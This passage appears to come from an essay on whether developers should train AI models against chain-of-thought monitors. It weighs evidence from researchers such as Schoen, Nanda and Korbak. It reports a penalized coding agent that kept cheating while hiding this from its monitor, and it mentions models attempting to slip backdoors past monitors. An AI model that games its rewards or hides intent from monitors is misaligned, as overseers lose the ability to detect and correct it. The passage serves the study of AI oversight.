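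The best evidence against penalizing the trace is OpenAI's penalized coding agent, which kept cheating while the monitor became almost useless. Bronson Schoen, who led the study of o3's odd vocabulary, argues in a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that developers who train against bad behavior can still look for warning signs in the trace. If they train against the trace, they have to look inside the network instead, and if they then train against those internal signs too, they may have no reliable check left. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful method until somebody proves that it causes hiding, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

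The essay favors some training on traces. It quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who sees no reason in principle to allow training on a model's behavior but forbid training on its internal states. He thinks whether to train on internal states depends on evidence that researchers don't yet have.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Sonnet 3.7 could not use its reasoning to get better backdoors past two monitors at once, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that traces stayed monitorable when the trace reward did not conflict with the task reward. Mutual-information training is more direct evidence, because it applies training pressure to traces and makes them easier to monitor. A ban on all training on traces would rule out this method.

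There is less disagreement about penalties for cheating. The essay predicts that a simple penalty would teach models misbehavior that is hard to detect. It instead suggests having a language model describe what went wrong, turning the description into a general principle, and training the model to follow that principle. Korbak and colleagues warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving traces could rule out useful safety methods. They think a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

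The main disagreement is over how much evidence a developer needs before training on traces. The essay's plan to keep some detectors out of training works only if those detectors can catch what the others miss. Nanda thinks this may be possible because there are many ways to inspect a network, and training that defeats one may leave another intact. Schoen worries that companies will train on traces without a detector they have good reason to trust.
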